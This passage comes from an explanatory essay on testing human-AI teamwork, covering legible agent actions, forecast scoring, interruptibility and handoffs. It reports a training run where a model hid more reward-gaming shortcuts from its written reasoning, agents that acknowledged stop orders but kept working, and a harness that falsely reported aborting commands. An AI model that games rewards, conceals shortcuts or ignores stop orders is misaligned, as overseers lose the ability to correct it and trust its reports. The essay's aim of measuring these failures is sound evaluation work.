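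Goyal and colleagues also add the observer's attention to the formula by dividing every cost by a number λ, which is higher when the observer is distracted. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probabilities in the worked example from 0.88 to 0.73 for the direct path and from 0.97 to 0.85 for the exaggerated one. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

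An agent's actions can also show how it has understood its partner, as a relevant reply does in conversation. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helps a person steer it, infers where the person wants to go, and moves to reveal its guess. People could see when the guess was right and let the robot take over sooner, which reduced their effort by 27%.

### From movements to edits and clicks

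A software agent's first few edits can also show what it intends to do. Its actions are separate steps, so a tester can count steps instead of measuring time. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) define a plan's legibility as a weighted average over its opening sequences (the first step, the first two steps, and so on). The weights can favour early steps, although their tests weighted all steps equally. To judge how well the observed steps fit a goal, they divide the length of the shortest plan for that goal by the length of the shortest plan that includes those steps.

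Persiani and Hellström generated up to 200 plans for each of 90 problems, ten in each of nine standard planning domains, and chose the most legible. The observer was a program that considered four possible goals. In a simulated campus, legibility rose by 32% for plans that were 10% longer. In a parcel-delivery domain, both legibility and plan length tripled. Plans for stacking blocks became six times as long, because repeating certain loops raised the legibility score. This was the same runaway exaggeration seen with the robot arm, and Persiani and Hellström also had to penalise long plans to stop it. They have not yet tested whether people find the chosen plans clearer.

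Software agents can sometimes make their goal clear without extra work by changing the order of their steps. Suppose a coding agent is moving a shop's website to a new payment company, while its user thinks it may only be updating the old company's software. Both jobs require changes to the same settings file, so the agent can show the user immediately which job it is doing by installing the new company's software before it edits that file.

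The assumption of efficiency is harder to apply to AI agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer sees everything. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. If such an agent opens ten irrelevant files because it is lost, an observer who assumes it is efficient will look for a goal that explains all ten.

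The possible goals are also less clear. The robot arm had two objects to choose from, but a request to "tidy up this project" could mean dozens of things. As in the hallway, it may be more useful to ask a narrow question, such as whether the agent is about to delete files or only move them. A tester has to decide which alternatives matter to the user before calculating any probabilities.

### When the user sees only part of the work

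Users of software agents often see only some of the agents' actions. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) addresses a similar problem in mazes where most corridors are hidden from the observer. In one maze, the planner sends the agent through one of the few visible cells early on to give the observer some evidence. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a method that rewards each action for indicating the goal on its own, which would suit a user who checks only occasionally.

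*From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites several studies in which more detail about an agent's steps made its behaviour harder to understand. One participant in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) found the agent easy to follow once the screen previewed its clicks ("OK, it's clicking this"), but previewing a click does not show its purpose.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 115 software practitioners keep track of coding agents. About 74% said they review the agent's changes, and 67% said they check its reasoning or logs. Although 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do, 63% sometimes doubted that the agents were taking the actions they claimed. Many also use predictability as a safety check. Among those asked about permissions, 67% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

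Unlike the robot arm, a software agent can tell the user its goal. The user then no longer has to infer the goal from the agent's actions and can instead check whether each action fits it. Legible actions still matter when the stated goal is vague, out of date or wrong. Whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does is a separate question.

Written descriptions of changes are often unreliable guides to what changed. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 changes to reusable instructions for AI agents and compared them with the messages developers had attached. On average, a message covered 63% of the kinds of change made, and about 60% of the kinds that the messages mentioned matched nothing in the edit. Most messages gave an objective, but the same objectives accompanied every kind of change.

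### Scoring how early an observer can tell

To measure how early a goal becomes clear, a tester can show an observer longer and longer openings of the same run. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a model to predict which of 24 destinations a simulated pedestrian was heading for, given the first part of the path. The model was also given each pedestrian's earlier trips, and it did better than a model that had only the current path. A tester can plot such an observer's accuracy against how much of the run it has seen. Unlike a single score, the curve shows when a partner could safely begin to act.

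Language models can also serve as observers. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave several models part of a plan and an average of about 14 possible goals, and asked for the most likely goal or goals. They compared the models with a conventional program that looks for landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a certain goal must take. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The table shows the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of goals named.

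| Actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (1.3) | 67% (4.9) | 47% (4.6) |
| 30% | 59% (1.2) | 69% (3.5) | 37% (2.0) |
| 50% | 69% (1.1) | 77% (2.7) | 45% (1.7) |
| 70% | 87% (1.1) | 86% (2.0) | 55% (1.4) |
| 100% | 99% (1.2) | 97% (1.3) | 79% (1.3) |

GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests, named more than twice as many goals with 10% of the evidence as with 30%, so it had more chances to include the right one. This may explain why it seems to get worse as the evidence grows. Dragan and Srinivasa's score avoids this problem because it uses the probability given to the true goal, so an observer who splits probability among five goals scores lower.

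Gusmão and colleagues drew the actions at random from the whole plan, so an observer who saw 10% of them might have seen the last step. The table therefore does not show how early the goals became clear. It does show that the results depend heavily on the observer. With every action visible, GPT-OSS-20B identified the goal in 97% of cases and the older GPT-4o in only 45%. A legibility score means little unless the tester says who was observing, and a score from a model may not hold for people.

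A test of a software agent could combine these methods. The tester records the agent at work and lists the goals that the user might plausibly suspect, plus "none of these". People then watch the run one step at a time and divide 100 points among the goals after each step. The legibility score is the number of points they give the true goal, with early steps weighted more heavily. The tester also counts the extra steps the agent took to be legible. People should also guess the goal before the first step. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that people can often infer an agent's intent from very few cues in familiar work, and the agent should not get credit for what they already knew.

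The weights should match how people will use the agent. About half of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they check the result once the agent has finished. These users gain little if the goal becomes clear at the second step rather than the tenth, unless something prompts them to look before the agent finishes. The tester could also show a second group the same run with the agent's messages hidden. If this group scores much lower, users are relying on what the agent writes about its work, and the tester needs to check whether those messages are accurate.

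## Can people and AI partners predict each other?

Legible actions help an observer work out an agent's goal, but partners also have to predict each other's specific steps. Someone who hands part of a job to an AI agent needs to know what it will do next and where it is likely to go wrong. The agent also needs to predict what the person will do, or it may spend an hour improving a file the person is about to delete. These two abilities need separate tests, because a person may predict an agent well even when the agent predicts the person badly.

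### How to run and score a forecast test

In both tests, the tester pauses the work at moments chosen in advance and asks one partner to predict what the other will do next, or whether the other will get the next part right. The partner also estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. The forecasts stay private because a partner who hears one might change course.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything else about it. The tester can correct for this with

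accuracy over baseline = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and 1 means every forecast was right. For forecasts of the next action, the baseline can be to guess the most common action or to guess that the last action will repeat.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score accounts for this by averaging (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best score on average by giving their honest probability. For example, someone who believes success is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and a worse score of 0.30 if they say 100%.

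Suppose an agent processes ten invoices and gets eight right. Ana knows only its overall record, so she gives each invoice an 80% chance of being processed correctly. Ben has noticed that the agent has trouble with foreign currencies, so he gives the three foreign invoices a 30% chance and the other seven 95%. Cleo has noticed the same problem, but she gives the foreign invoices 0% and the others 100%. Two of the foreign invoices go wrong, and the other eight invoices go right.

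| Forecaster | Accuracy | Accuracy over baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 90% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Cleo | 90% | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Ben and Cleo are equally accurate, but Cleo was certain that the agent would fail on a foreign invoice it got right. A real test needs far more than ten forecasts, because with only ten, one invoice changes accuracy by ten percentage points. The tester should also ask the same questions of people who have never worked with the agent. If those people predict the agent as well as its regular users do, the users' experience has not helped them predict it.

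### Learning where an AI fails

Ben has what researchers call a mental model of the agent, a simplified picture of how it behaves that he uses to make predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people form these models. In its online game, workers decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers who accept Marvin's advice earn four cents if it is right and lose 16 cents if it is wrong. They can instead press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The game assigns the defects at random, so workers can't learn to spot them and can make money only by learning when Marvin fails.

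In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that the colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Workers earned more when Marvin's failures followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. One AI system can therefore be more useful to a person than another with the same accuracy, because its failures are easier to learn.

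Randomness in Marvin's failures made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, workers' choices still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

The payments may explain part of this last result. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, so accepting its advice on them earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. Even workers who understood the rule perfectly had little reason to accept the advice rather than press "compute". Asking workers to predict whether Marvin would be right would have separated what they knew from what they thought was worth the risk. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove careless ones, so people in general may learn more slowly than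 the workers who remained.

A good mental model can also help people prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers gave the AI hidden weaknesses. For example, the AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could use their own units to draw enemies away from that corner.

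### When a more accurate update hurts the team

A person's mental model of an AI can become wrong when the developer updates the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

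Their compatibility score measures how much of the old version's success the new one keeps:

C = number of cases both versions get right ÷ number of cases the old version gets right

If the old version got 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85 right, including 70 of those 80, then C = 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. Accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the new version fails on one in eight of the cases where users could rely on the old one.

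To test the effect on people, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a 150-round game. Teams earned more if the update added no new kinds of error. When it did, they earned less than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to relearn its weaknesses. Performance later settled, so a tester who measures only the first few rounds after an update will overestimate the lasting harm.

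Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The researchers trained classifiers on records of reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve such a large increase in data, so these figures may overstate the usual problem. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made the updates more compatible, at first with little loss of performance.

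A tester could calculate the same score for two versions of a language model, but would have to run each version several times because a model can give different answers to the same request. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each task right on each run, its compatibility score with itself is only 0.8, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Forecasting what language models do

Unlike Marvin, which follows a fixed rule, a language model agent can take many different actions. Few studies so far have tested how well people forecast such an agent's next step. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) reports similar tests, but with people and scripted agents. In one study, 25 people watched the first 20 moves of someone acting out a simple routine in a simulated environment and predicted the next five. In another, people predicted the moves of scripted agents in the same way. The paper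 also introduces ROTE, an AI method that infers a short program to explain the moves it has seen. ROTE predicted people's next moves as accurately as human observers did. However, those people were following set routines, which probably made them more regular than people at work.

In most recent studies of language models, a program makes the forecasts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether an observer can infer a model's beliefs from some of its responses and use them to predict its other decisions. Harder versions of the test cover kinds of instruction and subject areas that the observer has not seen. Users do something similar when they see a model handle one job and decide whether to trust it with another. One measure is the concordance index, the share of cases in which the forecasts put the outcomes in the right order. It does not measure how accurate the probabilities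 are. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 50% to everything that doesn't gets a perfect score, so a Brier score is a useful addition.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tests forecasts of a coding agent's next action, including both the tool and its target, at 7,616 points in 488 runs. The agent's recent tool output was the best guide to what it would do next. Predicting which file it would open was easier than predicting the words it would search for, and a single accuracy figure would hide this difference.

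The study also avoids a common way of inflating accuracy. Its forecasting program ranks a list of candidate actions, and the researchers counted a miss whenever the agent did something that wasn't on the list. If they had dropped those cases, the right action would have been among the top three 61% of the time, but nobody can know in advance whether the list contains the right action. A test with human forecasters should also count a miss when the agent does something that nobody thought of.

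### Can an AI forecast a person?

Researchers have more data on how well AI predicts people, because recordings of people using computers show what each person did next. *COGENT* (2026) describes a simulated user for computer tasks. In November 2026, it predicted people's exact next action 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% and 53.7% for two other agents. It predicted the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% and 80.9%. When it got the type right, it still got the details wrong about three times in ten, for example by clicking in the wrong place.

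*COGENT* also matched the overall mix of people's actions more closely than the other agents did. This is useful in a simulated user, but a partner also needs to predict when a person will take each action. A system could click 60% of the time, as people do, and still put many of those clicks at the wrong moments. *COGENT*'s behaviour also still differed from people's substantially more than people's behaviour differed from one another's.

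Forecasts of several steps are harder to score. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which someone switches between a cricket match and a dashboard for machine-learning experiments. One forecast of the next eight actions scored 0.52. It predicted that the person would open a new tab and type the dashboard's address, but the person went back to a tab that was already open. Another forecast got this right and scored 0.72. Both predicted that the person would keep switching between cricket and work, which anyone watching could have guessed. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside the score for that simple guess.

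A model may also predict people well only on questions like those it has seen. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) examines Centaur, a model whose developers said it could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. When the researchers reworded moral scenarios, the answers of Centaur and three other models no longer consistently matched people's. Centaur and Llama 3.1 70B did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but all four are now old. The method remains useful because a tester can reword a situation and check whether a model's forecasts change the way people's behaviour does.

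### Answering questions about a partner and adapting to one

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Many tests measure it by asking a model questions, such as where a character in a story will look for a lost object. A correct answer shows that the model can make the inference when asked, but not that it will make the inference, or use it, during a task.

*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) tests an agent that models what its teammates know as they exchange messages, and predicts whether each will answer a problem correctly. The agent correctly predicted 48% of their wrong answers. A coin toss would catch about as many, but it would also mark half the right answers as wrong, whereas the study reports that the agent predicted right answers accurately. The study also measured how well the agent answered problems itself. With four teammates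 to communicate with, it did 20% better than a person in the same position.

An agent can also work well with people without answering any questions about them. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained agents to play a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen and earn points for serving onion soup. They trained one agent only with copies of itself, and another while randomly changing how much reward the chefs got for particular jobs, which exposed it to many styles of play. In tests with 59 people, teams with the second agent served more soup in four of the five kitchens. This shows that the agent works well with a range of partners, but not that it distinguishes between them.

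A paired test could show whether an agent uses its predictions about a partner. Suppose a person in a cooking game always fetches the onions. The tester asks the agent who will fetch the next one, then lets it act. If it answers correctly but goes for the onion itself, it isn't using its prediction. If it leaves the onion alone, it may have adapted, or it may never fetch onions at all. The tester therefore repeats the game with a person who never fetches onions, and counts the agent as adapting only if it leaves them to the first person and fetches them when playing with the second.

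### Predictability and what people like

Some studies ask people to rate how predictable a partner is, which is easier than collecting forecasts. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) did this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can give each other only a few kinds of hint. Each of 241 people played with two of eight AI agents and rated them on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. The agents either followed written rules or were trained by reinforcement learning, and none was a language model. One agent, RandomBot, made random moves.

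The researchers then looked for measures that correlated with the combined ratings. All the measures in the table except the joint score come from games between AI agents.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings, all agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
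| Variety of actions | −0.09 (n.s.) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Instantaneous coordination, which is roughly how closely one player's move is tied to the partner's next move, had the strongest correlation with the ratings. The score that the person and the agent achieved together had a weaker correlation. Some other measures did better than this joint score only when the analysis included RandomBot, which scored badly on almost everything and which people disliked. Without RandomBot, an agent's score with a copy of itself was less informative than the joint score.

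Even the best measure, with a correlation of 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 4% for the joint score. Siu and colleagues fitted a curve for instantaneous coordination and a straight line for the other measures, which may have given it an advantage. With only eight agents, one unusual agent can change the results a lot, as RandomBot did.

People disliked moves that looked irrational. They could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% came when the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by 26% of the scale with a one-percentage-point increase in how often it discards a card it should know is playable. But apart from RandomBot, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves,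 so the estimate goes beyond the data.

More varied partners tended to get higher ratings once RandomBot was excluded. A partner can be both varied and predictable, since a good Hanabi player does different things in different situations and a teammate who follows the game can see why. Siu and colleagues expect people to prefer more repetitive partners in other work, such as manufacturing.

McDonald and Gonzalez looked at whether having control over an AI partner makes it seem more predictable. In a second experiment, 116 people played the kitchen game with three versions of one agent. In one version, participants could encourage or discourage two jobs, handling the onions and delivering the soup. In another, they could see these settings but not change them, and in the third they could not see them.

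On a 21-step scale, people rated the controllable agent about 2.1 steps more predictable than the one with hidden settings, and the agent with visible, fixed settings about 1.8 steps more predictable. When McDonald and Gonzalez compared the two agents with visible settings directly, adjusting for the score and for how well each agent seemed to follow its settings, the difference was 0.01. So the agents felt more predictable because people could see their settings. Control did make the agent seem more effective and more enjoyable to work with.

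In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability, but people may also have wanted a job of their own. Neither study asked people to forecast the agent's moves under each setting, which would help distinguish these explanations. People who feel they can predict a partner may still be wrong about what it will do.

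### Does an AI's written reasoning help?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A person who reads it may be able to predict what the model will do, but only if the reasoning mentions it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

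According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words associated with them, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The model and the run were both small, and neither was used in any released model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

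If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model left out of its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was taking more shortcuts.

Google's result concerns what the reasoning leaves out, not how well people forecast with it. A tester could measure how well they forecast by showing one group only an agent's actions and another group both its actions and its reasoning, then comparing the Brier scores of their forecasts. Some runs should include a shortcut that the agent takes but hasn't mentioned. In those runs, people who read the reasoning may be more confident than the others that the agent will do the job properly, and their forecasts may be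 worse.

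## Can an AI agent be interrupted and redirected?

Someone who can predict that an agent is about to do the wrong thing still needs a way to step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic of its coding agent. Experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Directability, one of the requirements of teamwork, depends on what the agent does after someone interrupts it.

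Interruptibility involves several abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. Suppose an agent is organising a work trip. If the user changes the dates, the agent has to revise its plan. If the user tells it to stop, it has to stop before it buys anything else. If the user closes the laptop overnight, it has to resume the next day without booking the same hotel twice. When the agent needs a decision from the user, it has to ask while the answer is still useful, and preferably when the question won't disrupt the user's work.

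Researchers have built benchmarks for how well agents incorporate changed instructions, resume work after an interruption, and ask people questions. Most of the benchmarks for asking questions score what the agent asks rather than when it asks. Only small tests exist for whether agents stop on command.

### Taking in a changed instruction

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which uses 165 tasks on realistic test websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The message can add a missing detail, revise a mistaken one, or retract a condition the user no longer wants. Together, the request and the message always amount to the original task, so the original answer still applies.

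The agent first works on the opening request alone. The researchers then replay this run, insert the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. Their main measure is the share of tasks completed within k actions of the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the interruption to complete task i. The bracket equals 1 if the agent needed k actions or fewer, and 0 otherwise. Each interrupted run has a matched run in which the message never arrives. The researchers score both runs against the user's final wishes, so the matched runs show how often the agent would have succeeded without the update.

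Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. With additions, it completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 44% within 30 actions, and Mistral Large 3 reached 23%. Opus's final success rate was similar for all three kinds of message, but its rate without the message varied a lot.

| Message | Opus 4.5 without the message | Opus 4.5 with the message |
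|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

An agent that ignores a correction almost always fails, but one that ignores a retraction and keeps the unnecessary condition sometimes still gets the right answer. Retractions are therefore the weakest test of whether the agent took in the message.

Zou and colleagues also compare the two runs of each task to see where effort was wasted. Each run can succeed or fail, so each pair has four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for Opus with additions, along with the average difference in actions and in tokens written between the interrupted run and the matched run.

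| Without the message | With the message | Tasks | Actions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Failed | 1 | 0 | +312 |
| Failed | Succeeded | 70 | −2.2 | −93 |
| Succeeded | Succeeded | 21 | −1.9 | +159 |
| Failed | Failed | 73 | +0.4 | +351 |

The interruption almost never made Opus fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Most of Opus's extra writing came in tasks that it failed with or without the interruption. On such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an average of 1,128 extra tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 2,624, while the other three models wrote fewer extra tokens than Opus. An agent that is visibly reconsidering its plan may therefore be making no progress.

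Zou and colleagues conclude from the small differences in the number of actions that successful agents often reuse their earlier work instead of starting again, but their figures make this doubtful. With retractions, Opus averaged 20.2 actions in the matched runs, so the interruption came after about 12 actions. But its interrupted runs also averaged only 12.1 actions, which would leave none for the work after the message. These counts therefore seem to cover only that later work. If so, Opus took about 10 actions after an addition, compared with 11 in an entire matched run, and an agent that started from scratch could produce the same numbers.

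The benchmark also lacks a run in which the agent gets the complete request at the start, so it is unclear how many of the 73 tasks that failed both ways were simply too hard for Opus. The runs with several interruptions have the same problem. Opus's success rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three, but each message supplied information the agent needed, so the rise does not mean that agents benefit from being interrupted more often.

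*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* removed a piece of information from each request and compared agents that received it at the start, at a set point during the run, or never. In one set of tool-using tasks, the missing information was what the user wanted produced. Agents solved 80% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had the information from the start, and 40% when they never received it. The rate was 78% when they received it 10% of the way through the run, 50% at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point was the first or second action. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway through the run.

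In InterruptBench, by contrast, Opus did better when the message came later. It completed 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. The models and tasks differ, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models did worse with later messages, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four positions, including the scores for each website. At least one set of results is probably a copying error.

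Robots are less likely to complete a new task when the instruction changes late. In *DeRail* (2026), a robot-control model called π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time when the instruction changed at step 10, but 34% of the time when it changed at step 25. Once the gripper was close to an object, the model tended to still grasp it, as robots in its training examples had done.

### Undoing finished steps

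Zou and colleagues describe their interruptions as informational, meaning they don't invalidate the agent's progress. A message can still make an interim result out of date. In one task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh when the user gives a different starting point, and an agent that fails reports times for the old route. But the agent only has to enter the new starting point. It never has to cancel a purchase or withdraw a message, and the user never tells it to abandon the task.

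Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) tested undoing an agent's actions in *Revisable by Design*. They divide actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a file. Others can be reversed exactly, such as creating a file. For a third class, the agent can only make amends, for example by sending a correction after an email or paying a fee to cancel a booking. The rest, such as a settled payment, are irreversible. If a new instruction conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken, no agent, however capable, can fully satisfy it.

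Their benchmark, StreamBench, has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Partway through each job, the user gives a new instruction that contradicts an action the agent has already taken. The agent can't undo the action and can only make amends for it. The researchers compared several ways of responding to the new instruction, using DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and a language model to score the outcome from 1 to 5.

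| Response to the new instruction | Score, all changes | Score, cancelled requirements | Finished steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0 |
| Carry on with it in mind | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 2.94 | 0.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 3.46 | 11.4 |
| (Told at the start) | 3.79 | 4.94 | 0 |

Agents had the most trouble with cancelled requirements. An agent that knew from the start that the user didn't want something scored almost full marks, but one that had to go back and undo it later scored only 2.94, little better than one that carried on as before.

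Going back to the first conflict discarded less than one step on average here, partly because the conflicting action was usually the latest one. If the user objected 20 steps after the conflicting action, the same rule would discard all 20, including any that were still valid. *REVISE* (2026) describes a system that judges each finished piece of work separately and can keep later pieces that the change doesn't affect. In StreamBench, added software also decided what to undo, so the row for carrying on is the best guide to how DeepSeek-V3 would have performed by itself. Newer models may do better.

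### Stopping when told

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents obey an instruction to stop. Agents received a notice to halt while carrying out a harmless check of a server. In 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, neither model stopped before finishing the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

In most of these runs, the notice appeared in the output of a command, not in a message from the user. An attacker could have planted instructions there, so agents have good reason to distrust them, and carrying on is not always disobedience. But in 20 of the GPT-4o runs, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the model acknowledged it every time but still finished the job first. All three models are old, and no published benchmark appears to measure whether current models stop when the user tells them to.

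Munirathinam also tested software that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared, and it worked in all 120 trials. Stopping an agent reliably therefore depends on both the model and the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case where the harness failed. When Ctrl-C was pressed during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three tries the command ran to the end and took effect.

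A tester should therefore check what happened after the order to stop, regardless of what the agent reports or the screen shows. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends giving the order at different moments, such as while a command is running or the agent is waiting for approval, and confirming that nothing new starts and nothing is left running. Stopping a robot is even harder because it may be holding something. In *DeRail*, researchers trained a robot model on the instruction "remain still", but the robot often kept reaching for the object when they gave this instruction partway through a task.

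### Resuming after a break

*ContinuityBench* (2026) adapts existing agent benchmarks to test how well agents resume interrupted work. It interrupts a run at a chosen point, leaves the half-finished work as it is, and has the agent continue with no information about the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full history of its actions. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks, interruption cut average success from 41.7% to 28.0%, a loss of about a third. If this average includes the runs with no handoff information, part of the loss reflects missing information more than poor use of it.

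The summary alone beat the summary plus history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. This is weak evidence that shorter handoffs are better, because if the two were equally good, chance would produce 11 or more wins about a quarter of the time. But it does suggest that adding the full history doesn't reliably help. One failure the researchers identified was that the richer context steered the agent too strongly.

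A short summary can also weaken a requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in which one agent had correctly found that a condition had to be met before work could proceed. Summaries repeatedly turned this condition into a caveat that the next agent could mention and then ignore. When the researchers passed on the condition directly as part of the task's state, it survived every time. A handoff for the work trip might therefore summarise the search for flights, but should record "do not book until the manager approves" word for word.

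The successor also needs to know which actions have already taken effect. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt, so its successor has to send the receipt without paying again. This is difficult if the first agent was interrupted before the payment system confirmed the payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the runs without a fault. Among those same runs, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time, often because they or their software repeated the action.

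Despite its name, UndoBench doesn't test undoing something because a user has changed their mind. But its method would improve tests of interruption. Sah and colleagues calculate

recovery rate = runs that succeed both with and without the fault ÷ runs that succeed without it

Replacing the fault with a break or a changed instruction would separate agents that handle interruptions badly from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. This matters because *Recovery-Bench* found that GPT-5 compared poorly with other models on fresh tasks but much better when continuing from another run's failed attempt.

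Success rates also don't measure the time a second agent spends rediscovering what the first had already found. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measures this in extra actions. It keeps the two coding agents, the half-finished code and the handoff point the same and changes only the information passed on, so any difference in effort comes from that information.

In a spoken conversation, an interrupted agent has to know how much the user heard. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results. The agents had been told to resume whether the user asked them to pause or asked a question, but on average they resumed 74% of the time after a pause request and only 49% of the time after a question. Google's Gemini agent resumed after 90% of pauses, but its information omission rate was still 43%. An agent that assumes the user heard everything it generated will skip what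 they missed, which is a failure of grounding as well as of memory.

### Choosing when to interrupt a person

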